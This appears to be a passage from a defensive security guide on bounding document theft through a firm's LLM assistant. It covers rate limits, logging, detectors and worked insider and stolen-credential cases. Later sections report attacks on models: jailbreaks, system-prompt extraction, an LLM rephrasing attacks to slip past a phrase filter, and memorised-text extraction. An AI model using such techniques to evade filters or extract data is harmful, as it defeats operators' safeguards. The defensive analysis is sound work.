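The firm should preserve evidence first. If it deletes prompt text after 30 days, it will lose the clerk's earliest suspicious prompts, from day 4, about three weeks after the alert. Two people should suspend deletion for the clerk's account and protect the encryption keys for the relevant entries. The firm should also save a cosigned tree head, the document versions involved, and the logs from the contract agent and the shared drive. Every copy needs a hash and a record of who has handled it, so the firm can later show that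 nobody altered it.

Lawyers should review the case before anyone reads the clerk's prompts. They need to confirm that the firm told its staff about this use of the log and that the search covers only the relevant account and dates. They also need to check whether local law requires the firm to involve employee representatives. In the EU, data protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, so the firm should never decide the outcome on the alert alone.

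At first, only the people working on the case should know the clerk's name. These are normally an investigator, a lawyer, someone from human resources and the data protection officer. Telling the clerk's manager too early could damage the clerk's reputation or warn an accomplice. The investigator can check the project list without naming anyone, and may find that the clerk was covering for a sick colleague.

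Revoking the clerk's access would stop further losses, but it would also reveal the investigation. If documents are leaving slowly, the firm may prefer to keep a fuller log for a fixed period while it secures the evidence. If hundreds are leaving every minute, it should revoke access immediately. Secretly altering the assistant's answers would be a poor choice, because the clerk might use them in the firm's own work.

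The investigator also has to consider whether someone else used the account. Even if the clerk's access token is bound to a key, malicious software on the clerk's laptop could have sent the queries. The firm should contact the clerk by phone or in person, because an intruder may be reading the clerk's messages.

Before deciding on any discipline, the firm should show the clerk the daily counts and relevant documents, and let them respond with a colleague or representative present. Someone outside the investigation should hear any appeal. If the clerk has an innocent explanation, the firm should restore the normal limits, tell everyone who knew about the case that it is closed, and delete the extra copies once it has no legal duty to keep them.

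## How the controls combine to bound a loss

Some documents will have left the firm by the time it investigates the clerk. But if several controls work together, the firm can calculate in advance the most that one caller could take before somebody stops them.

### The loss bound

A thief can spend any saved-up allowance at once and then continue at the permitted rate until the firm notices and cuts off access. The loss L is therefore at most

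L ≤ b + r × (T_d + T_r)

Here b is the burst allowance, r is the permitted rate, T_d is the time from the first stolen document to the alert, and T_r is the time from the alert until access ends. This is the token-bucket limit, b + rt, with t = T_d + T_r, the time the thief has to take documents.

OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit security organisation, does a similar calculation in reverse, working out how long an attack would take from the number of requests it needs. At one request a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about seven days, which gives defenders a chance to notice it.

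Suppose the example firm allows each account 200 queries in any 24 hours, and each query fetches 5 documents. The firm detects a theft after two days and immediately stops renewing the thief's access token, which lasts at most another hour. The thief therefore has at most 49 hours, enough time to use three daily allowances. The thief can make at most 600 queries and fetch 3,000 documents, or 3% of the collection.

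The number of documents a thief can take depends on how the gateway counts usage. A token bucket that holds 200 credits and refills at 200 a day would allow about 3,040 documents. If the quota instead resets at midnight, a thief who starts at 23:30 can use four daily allowances and take 4,000.

| Situation | Most documents taken | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| One account, stopped after 49 hours | 3,000 | 3% |
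| The same, but the alert comes at 18:00 on Friday and nobody reads it until 09:00 on Monday | 5,000 | 5% |
| Ten unlinked accounts, each stopped after 49 hours | 30,000 | 30% |
| One account with no daily cap, at one query a second | 100,000 | 100% |

Without the daily cap, a script would finish long before an alert arrived two days later. The firm would have to detect and stop the script within ten minutes to keep the loss to 3,000 documents.

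Linking the ten accounts after the first alert protects the other nine allowances if the thief uses the accounts one after another, but it comes too late if the thief uses them all at once. If all ten accounts belonged to one team, the earlier team budget would limit the loss to 5,000 documents in either case.

The monthly budget lowers the maximum further, to 1,000 documents for a thief with a typical employee's account.

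### Conditions for the bound

The system must log every request under the right caller, including the searches that agents make. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, points out that one request may start several model calls. If 200 requests each started an agent that made 400 searches, the agents could fetch 400,000 documents, including repeats. A cap on requests alone would not limit the loss, so the firm should count searches or documents.

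Each person must also have only one allowance, and nobody may change their own limits.

Detection time is the least reliable number in the formula, because the times given earlier for the cumulative-sum test are averages. Some thefts will take longer to detect, so a loss calculated from an average is not a maximum. The firm could run practice thefts from test accounts and use the time within which it detected, say, 95% of them. The bound would then hold for about 95% of similar thefts.

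Detection time also depends on the thief's pace. On average, an insider who takes 2 extra documents a day takes about 280 before the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm. An insider who uses the full daily allowance can take 1,000 before the first nightly check. The firm can lose more in one day of fast theft than in months of slow theft, so it should check running totals during the day.

### Memorised text and distillation

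For distillation, the firm or provider can count answers instead of documents. If a provider allows each account 200 queries a day and stops it after 49 hours, a pool of 5,000 unlinked accounts can collect 3 million answers.

Memorised text needs a different calculation because most attempts to extract it fail. *Beyond Indistinguishability* proposes a measure based on the expected number of queries an attacker needs to extract a protected passage. Suppose that number is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, and every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker limited to 600 queries then has at most a 0.06% chance of succeeding. If the expected number is only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the chance could be as high as 44%. The protection a query limit gives can therefore vary greatly between models.

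### An employee who is about to leave

Carla, an account manager at the example firm, resigns and decides to take client files with her. She has permission to open them, and she has 600 credits left in her monthly budget.

| Time | What happens | Which control acts and what it records | What the next control needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:30 | Carla signs in with her hardware key | The issuer creates a one-hour access token tied to her laptop's key, and records her name and the token's ID | Her name, to look up her permissions |
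| 17:35 | She asks for the first five client files | The permission check allows the search, and the system logs five document IDs | The IDs, to count distinct documents |
| 18:30 | After 50 queries, she has 220 new client files | The volume budget still has 380 credits, so the gateway allows her queries and records the balance | Her total for the day |
| Tuesday 00:00 | The nightly check runs | The cumulative-sum test adds her 220 files to 20 from ordinary work and subtracts 24. The result, 216, is far above the threshold of 40, so the detector records an alert | Her name, the counts and the folders, for a reviewer |
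| 07:30 to 08:30 | She takes another 130 files | The volume budget falls to 250 credits | The new total, for the reviewer |
| 09:00 | A reviewer reads the alert and learns that Carla leaves on Friday and has no handover task | The log records what the reviewer opened | A decision, for the gateway |
| 09:20 | The security team freezes her budget | The gateway refuses documents she hasn't already retrieved, and records who ordered the freeze | The 350 document IDs, for the investigation |

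Carla took 350 files in 15 hours and 45 minutes. She could have taken at most 600, the number left in her monthly budget. The alert went unread for more than half of that time.

If the firm had updated the cumulative-sum test after every query, the alarm would have triggered at her 44th client file, after about ten queries. Software could then have frozen her budget that evening. A freeze is fairly mild, because an innocent employee can still use the assistant and return to familiar documents.

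A more patient employee might start months before resigning and stop just short of the budget each time. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for such repeated near-misses, so the log should record both refusals and how close each account comes to its limits.

The bound covers only what Carla takes through the assistant. She can also open the same files directly on the shared drive, so the drive needs its own log and cap.

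### A stolen workload credential

The firm runs a nightly job that reports on supplier contracts. It can search only the 4,000 files in the contracts folder and has the usual limit of 200 queries in any 24 hours. One night it starts at 02:00, receives an identity token valid for an hour, and sends 60 queries in ten minutes. Somebody has left a debugging setting on, so the job also prints the token in a public build log.

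At 02:14, a thief's script finds the identity token and exchanges it for an access token. The issuer accepts the identity token because its signature, audience and subject are correct, and records the exchange, the new access token's ID and an unfamiliar network address. The gateway needs the job's identity from the access token to apply the right permissions and limit.

At 02:15, the thief's script starts requesting contracts by number, five per query, at one query a second. The permission check restricts it to the contracts folder, and the search system logs the document IDs. The volume limit depends on an accurate count of the queries the real job has already sent, because the job and the thief share one allowance.

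By 02:17:20, the script has used the remaining 140 queries and has 700 contracts. The gateway refuses the next query and logs the refusal, but the script keeps trying. By 02:18, the detector has two signals, the unfamiliar address and about 40 refusals in a row. Software then instructs the issuer to reject further exchanges for this job and the gateway to reject the job's existing access tokens. It records both actions for human review.

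The job's owner reads the alert at 08:00, finds the public build log and removes it. The prompt log lists the 700 contracts, so the firm knows which suppliers to contact.

The daily query limit stopped the theft before the detector did. Even if nobody had responded, the thief would have lost access by 04:00, because the identity token expired at 03:00 and an access token issued just before then would have lasted an hour. A static key would have kept working, and the thief could have taken all 4,000 contracts within a week. Without the daily query limit, the script could have taken them all in less than 14 minutes, and there would have been no refusals for the detector to detect.

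OWASP advises that containing a compromised agent should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The firm followed this principle by cutting off access at the issuer and gateway, which the script couldn't control.

MITRE describes a real case in which a group called Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to access Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The group sold that access through a proxy, and the buyers used it to generate abusive images. A volume limit on each stolen account would have capped the buyers' combined use of it, though the group could have switched to another account.

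### Removing one control at a time

In the first example, a thief with one account could take at most 3,000 documents. The table shows that example with only one control removed.

| Missing control | What a thief could do | Conclusion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Hide among 2,000 employees who share one service account | One person can take at most 3,000 documents |
| Role separation | Raise the limit as an engineer, or switch off logging | The permitted rate stays at 200 queries a day |
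| Append-only log | Delete the entries before the detector reads them | The firm will notice within two days and can list what was lost |
| Volume budget | Take all 100,000 documents in five and a half hours | Two days is soon enough to detect a theft |
| Detector | Take 1,000 documents a day for 100 days | The theft ends after 49 hours |

Without personal identities, everyone would share one account, which would need a limit of at least 80,000 queries a day to cover their normal work. One thief could retrieve the whole collection with a quarter of those queries.

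Without role separation, the firm risks tampering with its retrieval data as well as higher limits. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on LLMs, warns that an insider or someone with a developer's stolen credentials can alter the data a retrieval system uses. The review also lists missing logs as a separate threat, because attackers can then act undetected.

If a thief can alter the log, a daily cap still works as long as the gateway keeps its counters somewhere else. The firm would then know that the thief took at most 1,000 documents a day, but not which documents or for how many days.

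### Published guidance

OWASP's guidance covers nearly the full combination of controls. It recommends authenticating callers so that limits and detectors can apply to each one, logging each breach of a limit and possibly investigating it, and planning a response for every kind of alert. It also recommends an overall cap across all callers to counter distributed attacks. For logs, it suggests signed receipts with a timestamp from an independent service, which prevents someone who holds the signing key from backdating an entry.

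OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* likewise includes logging and anomaly detection among its measures against excessive use.

MITRE recommends that operators use short-term limits alongside longer-term quotas and watch for distributed requests, account rotation and stolen credentials. It says that such limits may not stop attacks that need only a few requests, and that logging may also deter attackers who want to remain undetected.

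NIST has made less progress on guidance for LLM assistants. It had aimed to publish a first draft of its AI control overlays, which adapt its general security catalogue to AI systems, early in the 2026 fiscal year. On 20 October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the LLM assistant overlay as a proposed use case. The page did offer a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. That outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is a discussion draft. The project changed its name after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

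### A partial test

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested combinations of related controls on four simulated endpoints. An automated tool ran 17 types of attack and counted the vulnerable responses.

| Defences | Vulnerable responses |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Filter that refuses known attack phrases | 25 |
| Request-rate, output-length and model-choice limits | 6 |
| All of these, plus authentication for tools and removal of credentials and personal data | 0 |

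Some of the improvement in the third row is misleading. That endpoint had no filter against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), yet the tool found no successful ones. Maiorano attributes a similar result for leaked sensitive data to the rate limit, which interrupted the tool before it reached the step that would have exposed the leak. A slower attacker might have succeeded, so security teams should also test each control with the rate limit switched off.

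Maiorano then had a language model rephrase the attacks. The phrase filter's blocking rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for attempts to reveal the system prompt. The volume controls performed as well as before, which makes sense because a count of requests doesn't depend on their wording.

The test didn't include personal identities, separate roles, append-only logs or a bulk-extraction detector, so it didn't test the loss bound. The endpoints were simple programs that returned scripted responses. A proper test would give people stolen accounts on a realistic system and measure how many documents they took before the defenders stopped them.

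### An order of adoption for a small organisation

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed rules wherever a security requirement can be enforced outside the model, with detectors to reduce the remaining risk. This is good advice for a company of 20 people, because a fixed rule works even when nobody is watching. A sensible order would be:

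1. **Identify every caller.** The company should give each person and program its own sign-in and delete shared keys, because permissions, limits and logs all depend on knowing who is calling.
2. **Restrict what each caller can search.** The assistant should use the asking person's permissions, and the company should remove files from the index that nobody needs it to search. This limits the loss even if every later control fails.
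3. **Set a rough daily cap.** A cap of 200 queries is five times the example firm's typical use, so it should inconvenience few people. The company can set it before it has any usage data.
4. **Store the log out of the engineers' reach.** The log should include document IDs and go to locked storage in a separate account. After a month or two, the company can use it to set a budget for distinct documents.
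5. **Require a second person to raise limits or change logging.** This takes more organising in a small company, and the second person may have to be an outside supplier. Until it is in place, the bound doesn't apply to the engineers.
6. **Add simple detectors.** Canary records and the cumulative-sum test are enough to start with. At the earlier rate of one false alarm per employee every 940 working days, the test would produce about one every 47 working days for 20 people.

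The company can add traffic-window detectors and outside witnesses much later, if it needs them at all. Twenty people sending 40 queries each a day would take almost two days to fill one 1,500-query window, and locked storage already prevents most tampering with the log.

A small company also can't have someone read alerts at night, so it should let software freeze an account's budget after a strong alert. The freeze should last until the end of the next working day, because the 24-hour expiry described earlier for automatic restrictions would end a Friday evening freeze on Saturday, before anyone had looked at it.
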